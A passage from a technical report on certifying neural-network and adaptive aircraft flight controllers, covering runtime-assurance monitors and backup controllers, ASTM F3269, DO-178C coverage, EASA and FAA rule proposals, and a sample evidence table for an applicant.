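The description of the learning rule is also ambiguous. The estimator resets its covariance, which determines how strongly it reacts to new data, when the prediction error exceeds a threshold according to the text, but when the error is at or below the threshold in the printed algorithm. The timing of resets matters because the listed forgetting factor, 1.015, is above 1, which makes the covariance shrink at every step. At 50 steps per second, the covariance falls by a factor of at least 1,700 in ten seconds, so the estimator almost stops learning until the next reset. A controller built from the text would therefore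 learn at quite different times from one built from the algorithm.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A controller can also adapt while its weights stay fixed. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, add a network to a conventional controller for a drone. They train the network in simulation on many variations of the aircraft and give it a series of recent observations, from which it can infer which variation it is flying. If its weights stay fixed in flight, it is a frozen controller with memory, like Gaudet's interceptor network, and the assessor can use the methods for frozen controllers, including the checks for hidden states. Its memory holds only the stored observations, so a disturbance can't leave a permanent change in the network as it does in k.

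Their design addresses a problem that affects online learning as well. A safety filter sometimes overrides the controller's command to keep the aircraft within its limits. If the adaptive part mistakes the override for an error in the aircraft model, it tries to cancel it. Raguse and colleagues prevent this by feeding the override into the reference model too. With e as the tracking error, K as the fixed feedback gain, ν as the network's correction, Δ as the modelling error and h as the effect of the override, the aircraft and the reference model x_m follow

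ė = −Ke + ν + Δ − h

ẋ_m = −Kx_m − h

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes h, so the difference the network has to reduce depends only on ν and Δ. Engineers originally developed this technique, called pseudo-control hedging, for actuators that reach their limits. The X-15's adaptation failed in that situation.

The cancellation is exact only if the override's effect is known, and the method assumes that the control surfaces can counteract every modelling error. A jammed elevator would violate this assumption. Raguse and colleagues evaluate the controller on a simulated aircraft, so flight tests would still be needed to measure how well it works with real sensors and delays.

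### What an authority can certify

For an adaptive controller, an authority can't certify one fixed response. It can certify the learning rule, the limits on what the rule may change, and the worst behaviour within those limits. For the pitch example, a requirement might read as follows, with illustrative values:

> While learning is on, k shall stay between 4 and 8 and change by no more than 0.5 per second. At every fixed value of k in this range, the delay margin shall be at least 0.19 seconds. With learning on, the loop shall remain stable and meet its tracking limits throughout 12 hours of simulated flight with the largest expected steady disturbance and twice the expected sensor noise.

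The second sentence lets the assessor reuse every test for frozen controllers, at the values of k that give the worst results. Finding those values is easy with one parameter, but a network with a hundred weights has too many combinations to search. The designer can instead limit the size and slope of the network's total correction, and the assessor can test or prove the worst case within those limits without knowing the individual weights.

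Tests at fixed values are not enough, because a loop can be stable at every fixed value of a parameter and unstable while the parameter changes. For example, the oscillation

ẍ + 0.1ẋ + px = 0

dies away for any constant p between 0.7 and 1.3. If p swings between these values twice in every cycle of x, the oscillation can grow by about 2.5 per cent per second. A learning rule driven by x² can change a parameter at exactly this rhythm, since x² peaks twice per cycle. The limit on how fast k may change reduces this risk.

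A proof can directly cover changes in the gain k as the controller learns. The disk margin of Junnarkar and colleagues allows the gain to vary with time, so a disk margin of about 0.343 at k = 5.66 covers any change in k between 4 and 8, however fast. But changes across that range use up the entire margin, so the designer needs a larger one to leave room for errors in the aircraft model.

The 12-hour simulation is meant to detect slow drift, and it should run for longer than the longest time between resets. If the controller keeps its parameters from one flight to the next, each aircraft in a fleet gradually becomes a different design, and no simulation of a single flight covers that. Resetting the parameters before every flight avoids the problem, but the controller then has to relearn anything useful.

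Software assurance does not fill these gaps. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers show that the code correctly implements its requirements. The rule k̇ = γx² takes one line of code, and a developer could test that line completely without finding out whether k = 20 is safe. A 2016 FAA study of adaptive systems attributes much of the difficulty to the system requirements. Before writing the software, engineers have to specify what the controller may learn, how quickly, and what the aircraft must still be able to do while the controller is learning. Konatala and colleagues report that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US national airspace. The gaps they list include undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving that a controller can't become unstable, and the lack of effective monitoring tools.

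## Adding a monitor and a backup controller

Where tests and proofs leave gaps, engineers can use runtime assurance to limit the harm a learned controller could do. The learned controller flies the aircraft while a verified monitor keeps predicting whether a simpler, verified backup controller could still recover. The backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method makes no assumption about the structure of the main controller, which can even be a human pilot. It therefore suits both opaque and adaptive controllers.

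### The simplex design

The basic version, the simplex architecture, dates from 1998 and has a main controller, a backup, a monitor and a switch. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's main controller performs well over a wide range of conditions, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the envelope of that simpler design.

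The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. The monitor therefore needs to identify the states from which the backup can still recover. Engineers can calculate these states before flight and store them as a formula, or the monitor can simulate the backup during flight. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check of the second kind, which works like this:

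1. The monitor takes the learned controller's latest command and predicts the aircraft's state one control step later.
2. From that state, it simulates the backup until the aircraft reaches a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as a safe circling path.
3. If the whole predicted motion stays within the limits, the command goes to the control surfaces.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over at once. Recovery is still possible, because the previous check predicted a successful recovery from the present state.

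This reasoning depends on an accurate prediction, and errors in the model matter more the further ahead the monitor looks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relies even more heavily on checks during operation, and proves that they can replace advance verification of the backup. In its simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

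### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned this design into an aviation standard, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers uncrewed aircraft but allows for use on crewed ones. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, it requires an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use them.

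The standard distinguishes two boundaries. The outer one is the limit the aircraft must never cross, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The inner one is the threshold at which the backup takes over. The designer has to place the threshold far enough inside the limit to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The designer also has to work out the system's coverage, which is the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the backup can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on runtime assurance only in those conditions. The standard gives no numerical thresholds or false-alarm rates, so the applicant has to set them for each aircraft.

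In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch, backup and input manager must meet the assurance level of the function they protect. If a failure of the flight controller would be catastrophic, all four need Level A, the strictest. The learned controller can have a lower level, and the standard is meant to let developers update that controller with little recertification. This arrangement is practical because a backup that only has to level the wings and climb is much easier to verify than a network.

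ASTM nevertheless warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller. Suppose the target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the learned controller brings the aircraft to the threshold once in 1,000 hours, the backup can fail in no more than one in a million recoveries. If it does so every hour, the limit is one in a billion.

### How early the monitor must act

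Suppose an aircraft descends at 30 metres per second towards a floor, the lowest height it may reach. The backup can provide a net upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, and detection takes 0.5 seconds. With v as the descent rate, t as the detection time and a as the acceleration, the aircraft loses

h = vt + v² / (2a)

The aircraft loses 15 metres before the backup acts and 45 metres during the recovery. The monitor must therefore act at least 60 metres above the floor, plus an allowance for model error. A fixed height would not work, because at 60 metres per second the aircraft would need 210 metres.

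The allowance has to cover several kinds of error:

| Condition | Height needed |
|---|---|
| As designed | 60 m |
| The backup provides only 8 m/s² | 71 m |
| The true descent rate is 33 m/s when the sensor shows 30 | 71 m |
| Detection takes 1 second | 75 m |
| The learned controller accelerates the aircraft downwards at 10 m/s² until the backup acts | 78 m |
| All four errors together | 154 m |

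Adding the four separate increases to 60 metres gives only about 115 metres, so an assessor has to calculate the combined case directly. The largest of the four increases comes from the learned controller's behaviour during detection. Since nobody can read its design, the calculation has to assume the worst command the controller can give.

The acceleration of 10 metres per second squared also limits the coverage. It requires lift of about twice the aircraft's weight, which the wings can produce without stalling only above about 1.42 times the stall speed. At 1.3 times the stall speed, the backup can provide at most 6.8 metres per second squared, and the recovery takes 66 metres instead of 45. The monitor therefore has to check airspeed as well as height.

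### How the handover can fail

The height calculation assumes level wings, so the switch can come too late even if the calculation is correct. If the learned controller has banked the aircraft by 90 degrees and the backup rolls at 90 degrees per second, levelling the wings takes a second, and the aircraft loses at least another 30 metres. The test team should start recoveries from the worst attitudes the learned controller can reach.

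An allowance large enough to prevent late switching can cause false alarms. With 94 metres of allowance, the learned controller can't descend at 30 metres per second in the lowest 154 metres, even when everything works. Researchers studying automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighters measured how late pilots were willing to pull up, and concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 30 metres per second, that is 45 metres, about half the allowance in the example. A designer who wants both safety and performance therefore has to reduce the errors themselves, for instance by detecting trouble faster.

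The handover can also jolt the aircraft. If the learned controller holds the elevator 5 degrees nose-down and the backup needs 8 degrees nose-up, an elevator as fast as the Citation's takes 0.65 seconds to make the change. This delay is longer than the detection time and isn't included in the 60 metres. Any integrator in the backup must match the elevator's actual position at the handover, or it will add another jump. Blending the two commands softens the jolt but delays the recovery.

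Repeated switching occurs when the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold. The learned controller may immediately make the aircraft descend again, so the two controllers alternate, which wears the actuators and can sustain an oscillation. Hobbs and colleagues describe a latched switch, which keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. If the learned controller has memory, the release condition should also cover its stored values, because the readings it receives while the backup is flying don't match its own commands.

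A sensor fault can give both the learned controller and the monitor wrong data. If the altimeter reads 30 metres too high, the backup starts the recovery 30 metres too low, even though the backup and the monitor are working correctly. Comparing the change in altitude with the measured vertical speed would not reveal a constant error, so the monitor needs a second source of altitude data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using a different kind of sensor makes a shared fault less likely.

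Acting on bad data can be worse than not acting. Hobbs and colleagues note that after a navigation failure, a ground-collision avoidance system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The fighter system therefore doesn't activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This prevents a dangerous recovery but leaves the aircraft unprotected, so the safety calculation has to include that unprotected time.

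### Why handling qualities need separate evidence

A monitor that protects a height limit does not check how the aircraft responds to its pilot. At 1,000 metres above the floor, a learned controller could add a delay of 0.3 seconds, which exceeds even the Level 3 limit, and the backup would not take over. A small, persistent pitch oscillation would not trigger the backup either. The applicant therefore still has to measure delay, bandwidth, damping and margins with the learned controller in command.

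The team should repeat these measurements close to the threshold, where a takeover during a precise task could itself spoil the handling. The backup also needs its own assessment, because if it stays in control for the rest of the flight, the pilot has to land with it, just as the AirSTAR pilot had to be able to fly the reversion mode. Level 2 may be acceptable after such a failure, but the applicant has to demonstrate that the backup achieves it.

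The fighter system also leaves a gap during landing, when it doesn't activate because the aircraft has to descend to the ground. A learned controller with a similar monitor would lose its ground protection in a phase that demands some of the most precise handling.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with stored terrain data. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

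In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in crashes where the pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

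Test flights can provide a bound on the failure rate, which the number of aircraft saved can't. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat organisation, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in 103 test flights. If the test conditions resembled those in service, the 3/n rule bounds the failure probability at about 0.18 per cent per recovery. This is excellent for a system that acts only when the pilot has failed to, but it is far above one in a million. A backup for a learned controller with full authority would therefore need proof as well as tests.

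The main controller in these cases was a human pilot. The recovery manoeuvre would work equally well for a network in the same situation, but a network may approach the ground at speeds and attitudes that pilots avoid. The developers also ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. That ranking helped pilots accept the system, which they might have switched off if it annoyed them. A learned controller can't switch the monitor off, so an authority might reverse part of the ranking.

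### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in 2024 that learned agents had flown it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agents but, according to DARPA, never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft's own systems can also disconnect an experimental controller that exceeds preset limits.

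The flights show that a backup lets teams test an uncertified controller in demanding manoeuvres, but they are weak evidence of the agents' reliability. Even if no flight had needed a takeover, 21 flights would still leave an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the probability of needing one in any given flight. The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights didn't all test the same controller. A safety pilot is also harder to assess than a software monitor, because the pilot's threshold for taking over can vary from day to day.

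### Safety nets for collision-avoidance networks

A safety net corrects a network's known errors in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, apply the idea to HCAS and VCAS, simplified collision-avoidance systems that issue horizontal and vertical advisories. They train small networks to reproduce a large table of correct advisories, then compare each network's answer with the table at every grid point. The safety net stores the points where the network is wrong. In service, a program checks the safety net first and uses the network only if there is no entry.

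| System | Points checked | Network correct | Size with safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 222.83 MiB |

The safety nets therefore correct about 7,500 errors for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. A conventional table for the full collision-avoidance system needs at least 4 GiB, but that system covers far more conditions than HCAS and VCAS do. Computing an answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the system needs only one answer per second.

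The combined system matches the table at every grid point. Between grid points, it uses the nearest one, whereas the original systems interpolate. The rounding can be large, since VCAS has 65 altitude values over a range of 16,000 feet, an average spacing of 250 feet. Matching the table also doesn't prove that the table prevents collisions.

The method would be hard to transfer to a flight controller. It compares the network's outputs with a table of correct answers, which exists for collision avoidance but not for elevator movements. An engineer could use a conventional controller as the reference, but the safety net would then remove the differences that might make the network worth using.

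### Checking a certificate during flight

Henzinger and colleagues propose barrier checks during flight, which can also trigger a backup controller. They tested these checks on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite. To work out which states the satellite could soon reach, the monitor needs the limits on the controller's commands but not the controller's weights.

The monitor has to look ahead by the time the backup needs plus two control steps, because each check takes time. If the backup needs 3 seconds and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look 3.2 seconds ahead. In the experiments, checks looking up to 20 seconds ahead took less than 16 milliseconds on average. An aircraft would need a guaranteed maximum time for each check, since a late one could delay the switch to the backup.

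Looking further ahead produced many more warnings. For one barrier known to be invalid, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the barrier fails somewhere in the region ahead, which the satellite might never enter. A longer look-ahead therefore gives the backup more time but can cause more unnecessary takeovers. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may still take over too late if the satellite is already close to the boundary.

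### Limiting authority or replacing the network

A designer can also permanently limit how far the network may move the controls, instead of replacing it at a boundary. Suppose a conventional controller flies the aircraft and the network may add at most 2 degrees of elevator. In the Citation's equations at 59.9 metres per second, a constant error of 2 degrees eventually produces a vertical acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared if nothing corrects it. The assessor can treat the network's output as an unknown disturbance of up to 2 degrees and show that the conventional controller can handle any such disturbance. That result holds for any network, including a retrained or adaptive one, and the method needs no prediction or handover.

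The limit must apply to the total movement, because even the small steps of Jansen's network can add up to 20 degrees in one second.

Limiting the network's authority reduces its performance even far from danger. A network held to 2 degrees can't compensate for damage that requires 6. It can still cause a small, permanent oscillation, because the limit doesn't reduce how sharply the network reacts to small errors. Replacing the network only at a boundary lets it use its full authority elsewhere, but safety then depends on the sensors, the prediction and the timing of the switch.

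Hobbs and colleagues describe an intermediate method, in which a filter changes the network's command only as much as a barrier function requires. The filter avoids abrupt switching but needs more computation than a simple switch.

Limited authority suits a network that improves on an already adequate conventional controller, but a network that has to fly the whole manoeuvre needs a backup. The two methods also work together. In the descent example, limiting the network's downward acceleration to 4 metres per second squared instead of 10 reduces the height needed from 78 metres to 67, so the monitor can let the network fly lower.

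## Presenting the evidence to the certification authority

An applicant can present good margins, a stability proof and a tested backup and still not get approval, because civil rules cover how developers produced the software as well as how the aircraft behaves. A learned controller can meet the rules on behaviour like any other controller, but the rules on software assume that people wrote and reviewed the design.

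An authority can check how an aircraft behaves without knowing how its controller works. For example, AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA has accepted a standard for small aeroplanes that limits roll and heading changes during a stall. In certain single-engine types, a pilot using the controls normally must be able to keep these changes within 20 degrees while entering and recovering from the stall. A test pilot can check this limit whether a neural network or a cable moves the elevator.

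Such tests can't come close to showing that a controller meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers can measure how fast pumps wear out by running many of them, but a software error is present from the first flight and causes harm only when particular inputs trigger it. Aviation standards therefore require a stricter development process for software whose failure would do more harm, rather than assigning the software a failure rate.

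### From the hazard to the software

Under ARP4754B, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out the worst effect if each one fails. That effect sets a development assurance level. DO-178C, the software standard, then ties the required evidence to the level. One part of that evidence is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run:

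| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Target for airliners, per flight hour | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in a billion | Every line, both outcomes of every decision, and the separate effect of each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | Every line and both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | Every line |
| Minor | D | No fixed figure | None |
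| None | E | None | None |

A pitch-rate controller with full authority belongs at Level A. Jansen's network could move the Citation's elevator at 20 degrees per second, taking it from neutral to its 17-degree stop in 0.85 seconds, and no pilot could recover from that near the ground.

The aircraft's architecture can lower the development assurance level a network needs. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent parts, ARP4754B allows Level A for one part and a level as low as C for the other. A network with an independent Level A monitor and backup could be a Level C item, provided that a network error has no worse than a major effect while the backup works. The network must still meet every Level C requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA gives a learned component no relief merely because it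 is a small part of a larger system.

### Why traceability and coverage say little about a network

Developers following DO-178C turn system requirements into detailed software requirements, and those into code. They trace each step in both directions to show that the code implements every requirement and that each piece of code is there to meet one.

An engineer could trace the gain of 0.7 in Jansen's linear controller to a requirement on tracking error, but none of the network's 4,481 parameters has a requirement of its own. Ribeiro, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, points out that the combination of weights determines the output, so reviewing them one by one is pointless.

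A developer can satisfy traceability on paper by writing the requirement "the software shall compute this formula with these weights". The code then traces fully to the formula. But no reviewer can confirm by reading the formula that it gives the aircraft a damping ratio of at least 0.35, so there is no evidence for the step from the formula to the aircraft's behaviour.

Structural coverage has a different weakness. It is meant to expose code that no test of a requirement has run, since such code may do something nobody intended. But the program for a ReLU network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and checks whether each sum is positive, so one test input runs every line. With 128 hidden units, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the same input also covers both outcomes of the only decision that matters. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that a single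 test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

The ten-unit trigger described earlier, which responds in only a billionth of the input space, would pass this check at Level A. Counting the on/off patterns of the hidden units would be more demanding, but 128 units have about 3 × 10³⁸ such patterns.

DO-178C is still useful because its tests and reviews show that the code evaluates the network correctly, finishes in time and loads the right weights. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers use mathematical proofs in place of some tests, which gives them a recognised way to submit the proofs in this report as evidence.

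The proof software must also be trustworthy. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that the tool is reliable) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Conventional tools are treated similarly. This favours proofs that are easy to check. An authority can verify a Lyapunov certificate with one eigenvalue calculation, whatever program found it. There is no similarly quick check for a reachable-set calculation, so the applicant would have to qualify the tool or repeat the calculation with an independent one.

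### What learning assurance adds

EASA extends the controlled process to the data and the training, and calls this learning assurance. The usual V-shaped sequence runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for preparing data and training the model, and the two together form a W.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the main objectives in EASA's guidance. Developers must show that their data are complete, accurate and representative of the intended operation. They must test the model on data they did not train it on, and state a numerical bound on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. They must also show that converting the trained model to its installed form does not degrade its performance. This check would detect the elevator drift caused by rounding Jansen's network to 8 bits.

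For a frozen controller, the average error on new inputs is straightforward to bound. Suppose each simulated flight gets an error score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23,000 fresh flights are enough to establish, with 99 per cent confidence, that the true average is no more than 0.01 above the measured one. This does not require access to the controller's weights. But the bound applies only to the average over the conditions sampled, and a controller with a safe average can still have a few fatal flights.

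These objectives fit reinforcement learning poorly. A supervised network learns from a fixed set of examples with correct answers. Jansen's network generated its own data by trying elevator movements in a simulator, and different early attempts would have produced different data. There is no data set to inspect in advance, so the developer has to justify the simulator, the reward and the choice of training flights.

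*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing academic method for building safety arguments to reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. No regulator requires the method, but an applicant could use it to organise the safety argument.

### The European rules

The European rules are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for assuring the AI, designing it around its users and dealing with ethical concerns. These standards apply to systems that help people or share work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded. A further proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

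EASA addresses reinforcement learning in a separate document, a proposed Issue 3 of its Concept Paper on AI, which it published on 3 June 2026 with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says that Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation.

EASA's concept papers aren't law. EASA described the previous issue as neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but said the agency could refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA has since applied its first two concept papers to real projects through special conditions, the same kind of rule the FAA wrote for fly-by-wire airliners.

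*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of Issue 3, gives some idea of the requirements a reinforcement-learned controller would face. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, so developers must define the conditions the system is built for and show that their training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative of those conditions. The defined conditions partly substitute for the traceability that a learning system lacks.

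Jansen's training would probably not satisfy the certification authority. Every training flight used the same speed and altitude, in a linear model without elevator limits. The network might still fly well outside these conditions, but the training scenarios would not be evidence of that.

EASA also classifies systems by the human's role, and a pitch-rate controller is hard to classify this way. At Level 2 the system acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no real-time human intervention. (These AI levels are unrelated to the handling-qualities Levels.) The Citation's pilot would command every manoeuvre but could not correct an elevator movement made a hundredth of a second earlier, except by switching the network off. An applicant should agree the classification with EASA before collecting evidence.

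Criticality is the harder obstacle. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept only applications whose learned parts contain no Level A or B items and come from offline supervised learning. Issue 3 widens the range of techniques and proposes lowering the required assurance level by one step for systems that clearly improve overall safety. The blog post notes, however, that this reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures.

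### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA has written fewer general rules. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it plans to work within existing regulations where it can and to start with less critical functions. But it acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

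The FAA fills the gap one project at a time, through issue papers that record how an applicant will show compliance. It has also held technical meetings with industry. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates verification methods for uses that include autonomous flight control.

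Both authorities expect to use a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, which will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue will cover only models that learn offline from examples and do not change in service, and only up to Level C. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments.

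The committee then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target of 30 June 2027. That analysis won't be a standard, so an applicant with a reinforcement-learned controller shouldn't expect an agreed method before the second half of 2027.

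A network trained to imitate a conventional controller is much closer to the draft's scope. Detailleur and colleagues proved one such network stable within a region. An applicant could also train a new network on the recorded outputs of a reinforcement-learned one, which would technically count as supervised learning. However, the new network would copy the old one's errors, so the authority would have good reason not to rely on that classification.

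### Approvals so far

The projects that have got furthest involve functions far less critical than flight control. Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe it as a deliberately low-risk trial at Level D. At that level, DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage or tracing code to detailed requirements, so the trial avoids the two hardest problems a learned flight controller would face.

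In Europe, EASA has worked on a system that would detect other aircraft and warn pilots of them. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought it might be certified early in 2026. Jansen and Kampen wrote in 2025 that civil aviation made no use of learned control. The EASA system does not change that, because it would not move the control surfaces as a primary flight controller does. The X-62A and Citation trials do not change it either, because they were experiments flown with safety pilots and did not involve certification for service.

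### Process, product or monitor

EASA and the standards committee put the most weight on the training process. EASA argues that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Since no amount of testing can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, they want confidence that the developer avoided errors during development.

A well-documented process can still produce a bad controller. Jansen's plain networks all came from the same simulator, reward and training method, yet most of them failed. An auditor who checked every step of that process would have learned little about any particular network.

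Bezzecchi and colleagues report a related objection from the FAA, which is concerned that the draft standard focuses on development and not enough on the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. Applicants would then show that the installed system meets those requirements.

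Some of these transfer directly to flight control. Sensitivity, for example, is the slope that determines the loop's margins. Others require a known correct output for each input. Jansen's network has no table of correct elevator movements, so the applicant would have to use closed-loop measures such as tracking error.

The Overarching Properties, which a group from the FAA, NASA and industry proposed as an alternative to prescribed processes, go further in this direction. An applicant would show three properties by whatever means worked:

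- Intent: the stated requirements correctly and completely describe what the aircraft needs.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Most of the evidence in this report addresses correctness. Innocuity is harder to show for a network, because the applicant would have to rule out unrequired parts such as the ten-unit trigger, and tests alone can't do this. Judging the product instead of the process therefore doesn't remove the need for the weights, and may increase it.

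Others would give most of the credit to a verified monitor and backup, as the ASTM standard allows. This also fits the current ceiling, because it could lower the network to Level C. But the lower level depends on the monitor and backup catching every dangerous error, and a monitor that checks only height or angle of attack would miss a 0.3-second delay. If that delay led to a pilot-induced oscillation during landing, the network's error could be catastrophic even if the backup worked perfectly. The applicant would need either a monitor that detects poor handling or handling evidence strong enough to satisfy a Level A assessment.

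For a small network without memory, evidence about the network itself should count most, because a proof based on its weights covers inputs for which training records provide no evidence. The authority still needs some facts about the development process, such as how many networks the developer trained and which tests it used to choose one. Proofs cover much less for a large recurrent network, so an applicant has to rely more on the monitor.

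### A sample evidence table

An applicant can make the argument easier to judge by stating what each result depends on. This table is for a frozen pitch-rate controller whose network has no internal memory. The values are illustrative, except those from the standards discussed earlier.

| Requirement | Method | Result needed | Remaining assumption | Who needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 pitch response | Frequency sweeps with several command sizes; tasks flown by test pilots | Delay below 0.10 s, including its confidence interval; damping and CAP in Level 1; pilot ratings of 1 to 3 | The aircraft behaves similarly between test conditions | Nobody |
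| Gain and phase margins | Inserted gain and delay on a ground rig; injected signals in flight | At least 6 dB and 45° in the worst case tested | The tests include the worst operating point | Nobody |
| Tolerance of combined changes | Matrix inequality | Disk margin of at least 0.83 at each flight condition | The linear aircraft model is accurate near that condition | Supplier and an independent checker |
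| Angle of attack stays within its limit | Reachable sets for short manoeuvres | Every set below the limit | Model errors stay within the allowance; the tool is correct | Supplier and an independent checker |
| Survival of severe gusts | Directed search, then random simulation | No failure in 300,000 severe gusts | The simulator and the assumed gusts are realistic | Nobody |
| No hidden sharp responses | Slope limit calculated from the weights | Slope below the limit used in the other analyses | The calculation used the installed weights | Supplier and an independent checker |
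| No harmful stored values | Review of every value kept between steps; long test runs | Each value has a limit and resets before flight | The list is complete | Nobody, but a reviewer needs the code |
| Correct installation | DO-178C evidence; comparison of outputs on the flight computer | All objectives for the assigned level met; outputs agree within 0.001 | The trained weights were suitable to begin with | Supplier |
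| Sound choice of network | Audit of the simulator, reward, training runs and selection tests | A complete record; final tests independent of selection | The supplier disclosed every candidate | Supplier; the auditor may inspect them on site |
| Recovery after a network failure | Proof and tests of the monitor and backup | Recovery from the worst state the network can cause | The sensors and the recovery model are accurate | Nobody |

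The results for the disk margin, angle of attack and gusts all depend on the aircraft model. If the model overstates damping at high altitude, all three can be wrong together, so the authority shouldn't count them as three independent safeguards. The applicant should present the supporting flight data once, along with the largest model error found, and show that each analysis allows for an error at least that large.

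Access to the weights is usually a commercial problem. Authorities already handle confidential designs, but the company applying for certification may have bought the controller from a supplier that doesn't want to reveal its weights. An independent laboratory can do the calculations and report only the disk margin, reachable sets and slope limit. The supplier can give everyone a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that the applicant can confirm that the laboratory analysed the version installed in the aircraft.

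EASA advises authorities to ask early what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. The applicant should bring a draft of this table to that discussion, before spending money on flight tests the authority may not accept.

### Retraining after approval

The FAA plans to approve frozen models, which it calls "learned" AI, before adaptive ones, which it calls "learning" AI. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that systems that keep learning may adapt in ways that degrade performance. A supplier can replace a frozen model with a retrained one, but the approval does not automatically cover the replacement.

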